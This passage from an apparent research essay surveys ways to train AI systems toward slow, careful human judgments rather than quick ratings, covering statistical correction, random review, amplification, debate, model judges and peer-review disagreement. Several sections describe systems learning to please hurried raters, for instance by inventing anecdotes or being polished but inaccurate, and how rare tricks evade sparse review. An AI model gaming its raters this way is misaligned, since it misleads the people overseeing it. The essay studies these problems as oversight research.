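| 5% | 39.6% | 27.1% | 21.9% |
| 10% | 31.3% | 25.9% | 19.2% |

With 1% of the data trusted, correction barely helped, but a model trained on mostly wrong labels was still right over 70% of the time. The researchers had drawn each label at random from the classifier's flattened probabilities, so much of the error averaged out. Hurried people would probably make fewer random errors and more errors that a single table of error rates cannot capture.

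### Correcting an average

Developers often need to know how good a system's outputs are on average, rather than which ones are good. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a method that can remove shared error from such an average, however large the error is. They had a machine's predictions in mind, but the arithmetic works for fast human ratings too. Take *N* outputs with only a fast label *f*, and a separate random sample of *n* outputs with both a fast label and a slow judgment *Y*. The estimated average slow judgment is

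(1/*N*) Σ *f*(*X̃*i) − (1/*n*) Σ [*f*(*X*i) − *Y*i]

where *X̃*i are the outputs in the large group and *X*i those in the small one. The first term is the average fast label. The second, called the rectifier, is the average amount by which fast labels exceed slow judgments. The 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the estimate by

1.96 × √(σ²(*f* − *Y*)/*n* + σ²(*f*)/*N*)

where each σ² is a variance.

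Suppose 10,000 lectures have an average fast rating of 70 out of 100, and careful judges rate another 100 lectures drawn at random from the same source. On those 100, the fast ratings average 12 points higher than the careful ones, so the estimated average careful rating is 70 − 12 = 58. If the standard deviation is 10 points for the gap between the two ratings and 15 for the fast ratings, the margin of error is about 2.0 points. If the careful ratings have a standard deviation of 20, the 100 careful ratings alone would give a margin of 3.9. Matching the combined estimate would take about 390 careful ratings, so using the fast labels saves some 1,450 hours of careful work.

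This saving requires the fast ratings to correlate strongly with the careful ones. The correlation in the example is about 0.88. If it were 0.3, the margin would be 4.1 points, slightly worse than ignoring the fast ratings. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this problem by choosing how much weight to give the fast ratings, and is essentially never worse than using the careful ratings alone. In the example, it would reduce the margin to about 3.7 points, so weakly correlated fast ratings would do no harm but would save hardly any work.

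The method could greatly reduce the number of slow judgments needed to check for divergence. With fast ratings as good as those in the first example, detecting a fall of a fifth of a standard deviation between two stages of training would take about 100 slow judgments per stage instead of 400. But the correction applies to the average and doesn't identify which lectures the raters overrated. Subtracting 12 points from every fast rating would leave their order unchanged, so a system trained on the corrected ratings would still learn to be polished instead of accurate.

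### Random careful review

Christiano proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a way to use slow evaluations during training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward in every episode. In the semi-supervised version, it receives one in only a small, random fraction of episodes, but it still aims to do well by that reward in all of them. The reward can therefore be a careful evaluation that would be far too slow to give every time.

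On the other occasions, the system relies on a prediction of the careful evaluation, which can draw on fast labels, clicks and the output itself. Evans preferred this option. If the system starts inventing anecdotes because they please quick raters, some lectures with invented anecdotes will turn up in the random sample and receive low marks. The predictor then learns that such anecdotes predict low marks, and they stop earning a reward.

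Human feedback on a small fraction of behaviour can be enough for simple tasks. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots with feedback on less than 1% of the systems' behaviour. Non-experts gave this feedback by comparing short stretches of behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that such sparse feedback is enough when each evaluation takes hours and requires research.

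Choosing outputs at random for careful review matters for two reasons. First, a correction learned from reviewed outputs applies to the rest only if the two groups are alike. If careful judges review only lectures that quick raters disliked, they will never see the polished ones full of errors, and the estimated gap between quick and careful ratings will be much too small. Second, if some feature of an output determines whether anyone reviews it, training can produce a system that does good work when that feature is present and otherwise pleases quick raters.

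Outputs can have different chances of being reviewed, as long as each chance is known and above zero. A developer with 10,000 outputs could review 10% of the 1,000 with the highest fast labels and 1% of the other 9,000, chosen at random within each group, for a total of 190 reviews. When the developer computes the average, each reviewed output from the top group counts as ten outputs and each of the others counts as 100. This focuses careful review on the outputs where optimisation is likely to cause problems, without distorting the overall estimate.

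Slow reviews also go out of date as the system changes. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an essay on Arbital, Christiano describes the usual workflow of collecting and labeling data, training a system and then deploying it, but he would prefer to keep training on a random sample of the situations the system actually meets. In the lecture example, the average fast rating was 70 and the gap was 12 points, so the quality was 58. After more training, the average fast rating rises to 78, but the gap grows to 25 because the system has improved its delivery and neglected its facts. A developer who reused the old correction would estimate the quality at 66 and conclude that it had risen by eight points. It has actually fallen by five, to 53, which only new slow judgments could reveal.

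Reviewing even a small fraction of outputs takes a lot of work. If a system produces 100,000 outputs a week, reviewing one in a thousand at five hours each takes 500 hours, the full-time work of 12 or 13 people. The 100 outputs reviewed in the first week would almost certainly include an example of a trick that appears in 5% of outputs. A trick that appears in 0.1% would be missing from the sample in nine weeks out of ten, though it would very probably appear in one within a year. Random review therefore suits systems whose individual mistakes do little harm, such as one that recommends lectures. It offers much less protection when a single bad output could be disastrous, because the disaster may happen before the first review that would have warned of it.

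### Choosing what to review

Because slow judgments are expensive, one option is to collect them only where they will improve the model most. This is called active learning, and its most common form is to label the items on which the model is least certain. Mallen and Belrose tried this after training on weak labels, buying correct labels for the questions where the model's probability was closest to 50%. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of $257 but made no difference at $1,025 or $4,097. They also had to pause between the two stages of training to get the labels, which would be a long delay if each one took five hours.

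The form of the question can matter as much as the choice of items. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, compared three ways of asking people whether words are positive or negative. They measured how long real people took to answer, then simulated the learning with artificial annotators based on human data:

| Question | Seconds per answer | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
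|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick and label the most extreme of four words | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needed the fewest answers but took slightly longer overall than picking one word. Choosing questions by the information they yield per second, instead of per answer, cut learning time by more than 57% compared with asking for single labels. The same approach should apply to slow judgments, where one item might take an hour and another a week. But all the answers in this study took seconds, and nobody has shown that ranking four fact-checks takes much less work than doing them.

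Using the model's uncertainty to choose which items get slow labels tends to miss mistakes the fast raters share, because the model's uncertainty estimates come from the fast labels. For example, a model trained on quick ratings might give a polished lecture full of errors a 95% chance of being good and an accurate but mumbled one a 55% chance. The careful judges would then see the mumbled lecture but not the polished one. The more consistently the raters make the same mistake, the more confident the model becomes, and the less likely the careful judges are to check it.

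Disagreement between labellers doesn't solve this. If two raters give a lecture 60 and 70, the careful rating might be 65, with one rater five points too low and the other five too high. It might also be 40, with both far too generous. The raters differ by ten points in either case. Li and Cai prove for their linear students that disagreements reveal how labellers' errors differ but not the error they have in common, however much unlabelled data there is. They also construct two situations that look identical without correct labels, although the developer should trust one labeller more in the first and the other more in the second. A few correct labels are enough to tell such situations apart, and the number needed depends on how many labellers the developer is comparing, not on how complex the student is.

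A sensible plan would therefore reserve some slow judgments for randomly chosen items, even though many will only confirm the fast labels. Items with misleading fast labels may share a feature that the developer can use to find more of them. The developer can use the remaining slow judgments to focus on uncertain or high-scoring items, but should still select at random, giving those items a higher probability. Mallen and Belrose always took the most uncertain questions, so the confident ones had no chance of selection, and reweighting cannot recover what careful judges would have found in them.

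## Making deliberation cheaper or imitating its steps

Random review and statistical correction work with a small number of slow judgments. A developer can also try to get more slow judgments for the same money by having models do part of a judge's research or replace the judge. Another option is to record the steps people take to reach their conclusions and train a model to follow those steps.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

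Ought's interest in slow judgments came partly from a larger plan called iterated distillation and amplification. In distillation, a fast model learns to reproduce the results of a slower process. In amplification, a person uses copies of that fast model as assistants and so gives better answers than either could give alone. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe the cycle:

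1. A person receives a question and breaks it into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions, and the person combines the results into an answer to the original question.
3. The model trains on these questions and answers until it can answer such questions directly.
4. The person returns to step 1 with the improved model.

At first the model answers at random, so it learns to answer only the questions the person can answer without help. Once it can handle those simple questions, the person can delegate them and answer slightly harder ones, which the model then learns. For Romney's claim, the person might ask which budgets Romney influenced, how much the state spent in each, and whether listeners would expect "cut" to allow for inflation. Nobody would have to spend five hours on the claim, because the person only divides the question and weighs the answers. A second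 model can learn to imitate that part too, which should take much less data than learning to answer whole questions.

Subquestions can depend on one another. One copy of the model can wait for another's result, so the method can follow a chain of steps like the one in the problem about quarters.

In the 2017 talk, Evans compared slow judgment to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. One of AlphaGo's neural networks learned to imitate the moves of human experts, so it could quickly suggest a move, which is like a fast label. During a game, the program used its networks to guide a search through many possible continuations. This search is like deliberation, and it usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. In later versions, DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choice, which made the next search stronger.

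Christiano and colleagues say the key difference between their method and Go programs is that no final score exists when a person combines subanswers. The person's way of combining them is the only definition of a good answer. In Go, every game ends in a win or a loss, so a flaw in the search eventually leads to losses.

Errors can accumulate because the model imitates the amplified answers imperfectly and answering a harder question correctly requires several of the model's answers to be right. Suppose that every answer depends on two subanswers, that one wrong subanswer makes it wrong, and that distillation adds a 1% chance of error at each level. If the errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of the simplest questions right gets 97% right one level up, 93% two levels up, and 53% five levels up.

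A person who notices that two subanswers conflict can stop some of these errors. But the assistants are copies of one model, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and a mistake they all make won't produce a conflict. If the person also overrates confident prose, each round of training will pass that preference on.

Christiano and colleagues tested the cycle on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 queries to the program, depending on the task, while ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. The cycle can evidently be stable, but they acknowledge that their tests don't show whether people can break up real questions this way.

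Their example of a real question is which of two designs for a public transit system is better. A model that imitated people's opinions would copy their mistakes, and evidence of how a system performs would take about ten years to arrive. A person could instead ask about each design's usefulness, cost and risks, then break those questions into smaller ones, down to finding comparable projects and looking up what they cost. The person would still have to make value judgments, such as how to weigh present costs against distant ones. Christiano and colleagues hope the model would learn these along with the facts.

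### AI help for a human judge

Without the distillation step, amplification is a person judging with AI help. The AI might criticise the work, split it into parts that are easier to check, or argue both sides of a question. Such help is useful here if it brings the verdict of someone with only a few minutes closer to that of a careful judge.

Google DeepMind ran an experiment close to this test. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked paid raters whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and compared their answers with labels from high-quality raters. The raters took roughly two to five minutes per sentence. Overall, an AI fact-checker was right more often than the raters (87.7% against 75.1%), but the raters did better on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. The researchers therefore tested nine forms of AI help on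 sentences of that kind, each with a separate group of raters.

Raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw the fact-checker's search results and the passages it had selected were right 73.3% of the time, a significant improvement. No other form of help produced a significant gain, whether it showed the fact-checker's claim-by-claim reasoning, its verdict, its confidence, or a short debate in which it argued for both verdicts.

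When the fact-checker was right, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they did worse than unaided raters, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The selected passages helped raters when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

By a later round, raters from the same pool had gained practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The passages no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy.

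Debate is meant for questions that judges can't easily check themselves. Two copies of a model defend opposite answers, on the theory that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on scientific and technical topics that few people know well. Judges chose between two statements, read three short turns from each side and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Judges who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which defended the false statement as often as the true one, did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

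The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. The researchers had balanced the judges' initial beliefs, and this group of about 90 people started below 50%. Random guessing after the debate would also have raised their accuracy, to about 50%, and 57.6% is not reliably better than that in a group of this size. A separate group of about 130 gives somewhat better evidence. Its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after a debate, though the rise was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. The group members then discussed the question for three to ten minutes, which did not improve accuracy further.

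A single adviser is also a weak baseline for debate, because it can mislead people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that when an adviser argued against judges who held mainstream scientific views, their accuracy on claims about COVID-19 fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. Judges did better with a debate. According to Carro and colleagues, earlier studies found that debate helps when the debaters can read a text that the judge can't see, but does not consistently beat letting judges answer directly when they have the same information as the debaters. The fact-checking results fit this pattern, since the raters gained most from evidence they had not found themselves.

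Giving raters the same help can also replace their random errors with shared ones. In a small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI-written critique of a machine learning paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped the four judge the paper more accurately, or it may have anchored them to one opinion. We can't tell which from a single paper.

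People can sometimes spot a bad suggestion. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked a model's ratings of teaching videos agreed less with errors the researchers had planted than with correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings about as rarely after a planted error (21% of the time) as after a correct rating (17%).

### Model judges that reason before scoring

A developer can also use a language model instead of a person to do the grading. Many models can now write out long reasoning before they give a score, and developers can often choose how much reasoning the model does. This looks like deliberation and costs far less than paying an expert for an afternoon, but longer reasoning doesn't necessarily bring the score closer to an expert's verdict.

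*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that model judges that reason first are more accurate on standard tests than judges that answer at once. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that the gains were largest on subjects that require a lot of reasoning. Both studies used labels from existing benchmarks, so they provide little evidence about how well these judges agree with an expert who has studied a case at length.

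In a more direct comparison, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety score AI-written research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, little better than chance. Afterwards, agreement was 68% for preferences held with strong confidence but 49% across all preferences, so discussion alone did not produce the improvement.

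The final test was limited to 92 pairs of proposals to which a confident researcher had given clearly different scores. Other researchers agreed with these verdicts an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched 48% of them at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time. No other model did clearly better than chance, though each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

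Some mistakes had little to do with how long the models reasoned. The models overrated proposals for answering the question that prompted them, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

The researchers' verdicts were also quick for such a difficult task. They had about six minutes to read and score each proposal, then about four more to discuss it, and some disagreements arose because someone had misread the text. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The objection seems fair, since even a perfect score would show only that a model could predict what researchers think after about ten minutes.

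Agreement is much higher when the judge has a correct answer to compare with. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave five models 200 attempted proofs of olympiad problems, each with a reference solution. The models' pass-or-fail decisions matched human experts' 80–88% of the time, whereas failing every proof would have matched 71.5% of the time. A higher reasoning setting quadrupled the cost of Gemini 3.1 Pro without changing its 84% agreement, but more reasoning greatly helped GPT-OSS-120B, a cheaper model.

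Without a reference solution, two experts may agree with each other more than either agrees with a model judge. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), two experts graded how AI agents had planned experiments. On individual cases, their scores correlated at 0.73 with each other, but only at 0.41 and 0.54 with the model judge's. The margins of error overlap, so the gap could be due to chance.

More reasoning can't supply a fact that nobody has discovered yet. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) took records of AI agents working on software and machine learning tasks and cut each one off at a point where the agent could have gone in two directions. They asked other models which direction had turned out better, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the better direction with the options in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Average accuracy was 62% when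 a decisive fact was already in the record, but only 21% when the evidence came from substantial later work. The two models tested at several reasoning settings wrote the most reasoning on the questions that depended on later work.

| Task | Standard of comparison | Model | Change from less to more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing research proposals (Baig and colleagues) | Researchers' verdicts after discussion | Claude Fable 5 | +12 points |
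| Grading proofs (Grayzel) | Experts' grades | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 points |
| Choosing a direction (Pan and colleagues) | Recorded outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.2 points |
| Choosing a direction (Pan and colleagues) | Recorded outcomes | GPT-5.6 Luna | +2.2 points |

A developer who wants to use a model judge should therefore measure its agreement with careful experts on the specific task, at each level of reasoning. Even good agreement doesn't guarantee a good reward, as Raychev and colleagues showed in their story-writing experiments.

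### Recording how people deliberate

A person's verdict reveals little about how they reached it. Evans hoped to eventually predict slow judgments without asking anyone for a quick guess, and thought this would require data on how people deliberate, such as their scratchpad notes and search histories. Amplification needs similar records, because a model can learn to imitate a person's subquestions only if someone has written them down.

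*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how useful such records are. In the study, 32 professional annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers and chose the more helpful or less harmful one, or said they had no preference. The software logged every click, scroll and mouse movement. Afterwards, the annotators watched a replay of their own actions and explained their reasoning aloud. On average, a rating took a little under a minute and an explanation about five minutes, so each explanation took about as long as five more ratings.

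The researchers then showed language models a few examples of one annotator's past judgments and asked them to predict that person's other judgments:

| Examples given to the model | Accuracy on harmlessness | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Ratings and interface log | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Ratings and spoken reasoning | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Ratings, log and spoken reasoning | 46.9% | 51.0% |

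Adding spoken reasoning to the ratings thus improved accuracy by one to four percentage points. With the best-performing model and number of examples, it reached 58.1% on harmlessness, 9.9 points higher than the same model with no examples. Using the time to collect more ratings might not have helped as much with this method, since accuracy hardly changed between four examples and eight. The interface log took no extra work to collect but made predictions worse.

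These are modest results for the effort. He and colleagues report that their method did not significantly beat a rule that always predicts a person's most common answer. They also warn that people who explain a choice afterwards may rationalise it instead of describing how they made it.

The experiment recorded the reasoning behind fast labels, so it probably understates what records of longer research could add. Someone who decides in under a minute has little process to record, but a fact-checker's searches determine what evidence they see. A model given records of how Alice usually searches might predict when she will be misled, which might not be possible from her past verdicts alone.

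### Waiting for outcomes

For some questions, time eventually provides the answer. The chatbots that learned to advise shoppers used simulated outcomes, but a developer can also train on real events. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, gave a language model news published before a certain date and asked for the probability that some event would happen later. A separate model with access to later news established what had happened. If *p* is the forecast, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the reward was

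*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

When an event happens, a forecast of 80% receives a reward of −0.22 and a forecast of 20% receives −1.61. Over many events, the model's total reward is highest when its stated probabilities match how often such events occur, so the reward encourages calibration as well as accuracy.

After training on 5,120 questions, the model answered 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its average squared error was 0.179, compared with 0.247 before training, which was barely better than forecasting 50% on every question. Its calibration error fell by about half. A model seven times as large but without this training had an error of 0.211. Turtel and colleagues point out that a model judge usually re-examines the information the forecaster already had, while an outcome adds new information.

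A model can also learn from outcomes to make better choices. Pan and colleagues told one copy of a model which direction had turned out better and had it write reasoning for that choice. They then trained a second copy, which saw only the original question, to reproduce the reasoning. The second copy's accuracy on unseen software tasks rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. When it advised an agent on 41 such tasks, the agent completed 33.7% of them, compared with 14.6% without advice. However, the advice covered choices that earlier attempts at the same tasks had already revealed, and a person facing a new problem doesn't have a list of such choices.

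A model trained only on outcomes may still fail to predict what Alice would endorse, because predicting an outcome is different from predicting a slow judgment. Outcomes are most useful for the factual parts of a judgment, such as how many passengers a transit line will carry. Turtel and colleagues used only yes-or-no events that resolved within days or weeks, but a transit line's ridership might take a decade to become clear.

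Often people can't observe the outcome that matters. A city builds only one of two transit designs, so nobody learns how the other would have performed. Pan and colleagues could compare two directions because agents had attempted the same task repeatedly, which people can rarely do with a career or a transit system. Value judgments also have no outcome to check them against. Planners can learn from passenger numbers how many people a new line serves, but not how much noise its neighbours should have to put up with.

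The verdict on Romney's budget also depended partly on such a question. The spending figures were already available, and no later event could settle whether "cut" should allow for inflation. Baig and colleagues faced the same difficulty with research on the risks of future AI systems, which has no ground truth yet to check proposals against. They had to rely on researchers' opinions, and before any discussion those opinions conflicted almost half the time.

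## Which deliberation should be the target

When no outcome can settle a question, a careful person's judgment has to serve as the standard, so it matters how much authority that judgment deserves. The case for relying on it is fairly strong. People who take their time can use evidence that they couldn't use in a quick judgment, such as the Massachusetts budget figures. They can also catch slips, as a few participants did in the experiments where they answered the same question twice. People also tend to side with their later answer, and hardly anyone who had spent a day checking a claim would go back to their 20-second guess. Evans and colleagues thought that building AI systems to imitate human decisions was promising only if those decisions were deliberate.

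People's preference for their later answer is weaker evidence of its quality than it seems, because they compare the two answers only after deliberating. Someone persuaded by a cult also prefers their later view. Doing more research can also mislead people, as it did those who searched online about false news stories.

### Two committees, one paper

Careful experts often disagree. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues measured how often when they chaired the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). They sent a random 10% of submissions to two independent committees and told neither about the other. Each committee's reviewers wrote reports, read the authors' replies and discussed the paper before the committee recommended accepting or rejecting it. The process took four months, so these verdicts count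 as slow judgments.

The two sets of committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%, if the 118 papers withdrawn by their authors count as agreements. Each set accepted a little under a quarter of the papers, and accepting papers at random at that rate would have produced 35% disagreement. Each set rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. They agreed least on which papers to highlight. One set chose 29 and the other chose 25, with only three in common.

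Beygelzimer and colleagues then showed the other committee's reviews to the people in charge of the disputed papers. In 48% of the responses, they called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did they think the other committee had been right. Some committees had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. More deliberation might have caught those problems, but it would probably not have settled disputes about how much a contribution was worth.

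An earlier experiment, at the 2014 conference, had given a similar result, with 43 split decisions on 166 papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, analysed that year's scores by dividing each one into three parts:

*y*ij = *f*i + *b*j + *ε*ij

Here *f*i is the quality of paper *i* that all its reviewers perceive, *b*j is the general leniency of reviewer *j*, and *ε*ij is that reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. On a ten-point scale, the variances of these three terms were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correction for leniency, about half the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

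One reason is that reviewers notice different things. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) broke the 2021 reviews into separate claims. They estimate that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that the whole pool of suitable reviewers would raise. Only a third of the claims also came up in the other committee. The papers clearly refuted 18% of the criticisms that a reader could check against them. However, a language model made that assessment using the final versions, which authors may have corrected after the reviews.

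Discussion barely raised the correlation between the committees' average scores, from 0.575 to 0.586. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) warns that reviewers on the same committee converge when they see one another's scores, which can look like agreement about quality. Huang estimates from public scores that two committees at ICLR, another machine learning conference, would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025. This estimate may be too low, since with four reviewers per paper the method gave 21.9% for papers that reached a decision, whereas the NeurIPS experiment found 26.6%.

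### The limit on any predictor

Disagreement of this kind limits how well anyone can predict a slow judgment. Let *p* be the chance that a randomly chosen committee would accept a given paper. Two such committees disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The best possible forecast of one committee's decision is *p*, and its expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*), half the disagreement rate.

With 23.0% disagreement, any predictor that knows only the paper must therefore have an average squared error of at least 0.115. Forecasting the overall acceptance rate for every paper would give an error of 0.175, so even the best such predictor would remove only about a third of it. A predictor limited to yes or no could be right at most about 87% of the time, compared with 77% for predicting that every paper is rejected.

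The 87% is higher than the 77% of papers on which the two committees agreed because a predictor can aim at what most committees would decide, whereas one committee's decision is a single draw from the pool. The rate at which experts agree with one another is therefore not a ceiling on a predictor's accuracy. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that reviewers at 46 conferences agreed on 61.0% of paper comparisons, and uses this figure instead of 100% as a realistic reference for a reward model. By the same arithmetic, an ideal predictor might match a single reviewer as much as 73% of the time.

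Knowing who is on the committee could lower the limit. Alice's part of *ε*ij is predictable if she always dislikes papers without proofs, but not if she was just tired that afternoon. Telling these cases apart would require repeated judgments of the same papers.

Agreement alone is not a good reason to choose a target. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers by the number of references would be consistent but wrong. Cortes and Lawrence prefer errors that vary to errors that always exclude the same kind of paper. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of language models can be much more consistent than human ones, but that consistency could come from shared habits as easily as from better judgment.

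Slow verdicts may also fail to predict later outcomes. Among papers accepted in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and citations after seven years (0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but real (0.22). The committees seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones, although the narrower range of scores among accepted papers may explain part of the difference.

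### Order, company and first impressions

A person's verdict can also depend on accidents of the deliberation, such as the order in which they consider cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave moral puzzles to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. In one puzzle, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a man into its path. The order of the puzzles affected the philosophers' answers as much as those of the other academics.

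The wording of a choice between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving them all also affected judgments. People tend to prefer the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble when they are described as deaths. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues were no less affected, and neither were those who said they already had a stable opinion. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed the findings.

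Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to reflect and made them wait before answering, which didn't help. The wait was only 15 seconds, so this is poor evidence about long deliberation. The results for experts are more troubling, because many of them must have spent years thinking about such cases.

People who deliberate can also form a principle from a first impression. In an earlier study by the same researchers, philosophers who saw the pushing case first were more likely to judge the two cases alike, and then more likely to reject the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman call the evidence for this carry-over tentative. If the effect is real, a view that seems to come from reflection can depend on which case a person saw first.

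The lecture *What Is the Role of Fast Processes In Not-Justified-Inferentially Judgements?* suggests that fast mental processes determine how things appear to us, and that where we lack knowledge, reflection has little besides those appearances to work with. If so, fast labels should predict slow moral judgments rather well, but the case for preferring the slow judgments is weaker because they rely on the same appearances.

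Two equally diligent versions of Alice may also reach different conclusions if they call different experts, each of whom raises only a small share of the relevant issues. A developer can measure the effects of argument order and choice of experts by giving the same case to comparable judges and randomly varying both.

### No natural stopping point

The target in Evans's talk was Alice's final verdict, but research on most questions is never complete. After five hours on Romney's budget, Alice might conclude that spending rose and the claim is false. After five days, she might have read enough about inflation and past uses of the word "cut" to call it half true, and a sixth day could change her verdict back to false.

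In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the same difficulty for an imaginary deliberation without practical limits. He considers defining what is valuable for a person as what ten copies of that person would want after thinking for a thousand years. One can always ask why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another set of copies to check the work of the first, because any deliberation can be extended further.

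A developer has to choose a stopping time and treat it as part of the target, so that the system predicts Alice's verdict after five hours rather than her verdict in general. The developer can then check how much the choice matters by extending deliberation on 30 randomly chosen cases from five hours to 40, or five working days, which would take another 1,050 hours. If none of the verdicts changed, the true rate of change could still be about 10%. If many changed, the five-hour verdict would itself be a proxy for the five-day verdict, and a system optimised for the former could diverge from the latter.

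### Considered judgments and ideal advisers

The political philosopher John Rawls judged deliberation by its circumstances more than its length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that his "considered judgments" come from people who have the ability, opportunity and desire to judge well. They are reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. A reviewer who spends five hours on a rival's paper may therefore still not reach a considered judgment.

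Rawls's method starts with considered judgments. People look for general principles that fit these judgments, then revise the judgments or the principles until the two agree. Rawls called this state reflective equilibrium. Carlsmith gives the example of Giovanni, who thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but acceptable to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child. Giovanni also sees no moral difference between the cases, so he has to give up one of these three beliefs. In the full version of the method, he would consider every plausible principle and all the arguments for it, which Rawls doubted anyone could do.

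Critics of reflective equilibrium object that beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be false. Someone who starts out firmly convinced that random killing is a duty might still believe it at the end. Defenders answer that the method exposes every conviction to all the relevant arguments, and that excluding some convictions in advance would require standards that themselves need defending. This answer is reasonable, but it does not guarantee that everyone reaches the same equilibrium, and Rawls accepted that even one person might have several. When two people reach different equilibria, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon advises finding the step where they diverged and asking whether either of them made a mistake there. A developer following this advice would need records of how people reasoned as well as their verdicts.

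Ideal-adviser theories go further and define what is good for a person as what a better-informed, clearer-thinking version of that person would want. This definition explains how people can be wrong about their own values even if no values exist independently of anyone's attitudes. In another of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. If he knew this, he would stop caring about its happiness.

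Carlsmith's main objection is that the theory doesn't determine which improvements count. A version of Carlsmith with full information might need a brain the size of a galaxy, and might prefer a world that the present Carlsmith can't understand. Choosing the procedure based on people's current attitudes doesn't solve this, because those attitudes may conflict or be mistaken. Using their improved attitudes instead is circular, since a brainwashed person may well endorse the brainwashing.

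A defender of the theory can reply that a vague standard still settles some cases. Some men are plainly bald, even though nobody can say how many hairs separate them from the rest. Similarly, the many plausible improved versions of a person might disagree about much but all reject a life spent eating as many bricks as possible. Carlsmith grants this, but concludes that these versions are only advisers and that people have to choose for themselves which to follow.

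But if the choice creates the standard it is judged by, it is hard to explain how anyone could choose badly, and explaining such mistakes was one of the theory's attractions. Carlsmith admits to having no worked-out answer. Still, the point about advisers applies directly to predicted judgments. A system can tell Alice that she would probably give a lecture a low mark after checking it, but it isn't entitled to hide the lecture from her just because the prediction is accurate.

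### When the system supplies the evidence

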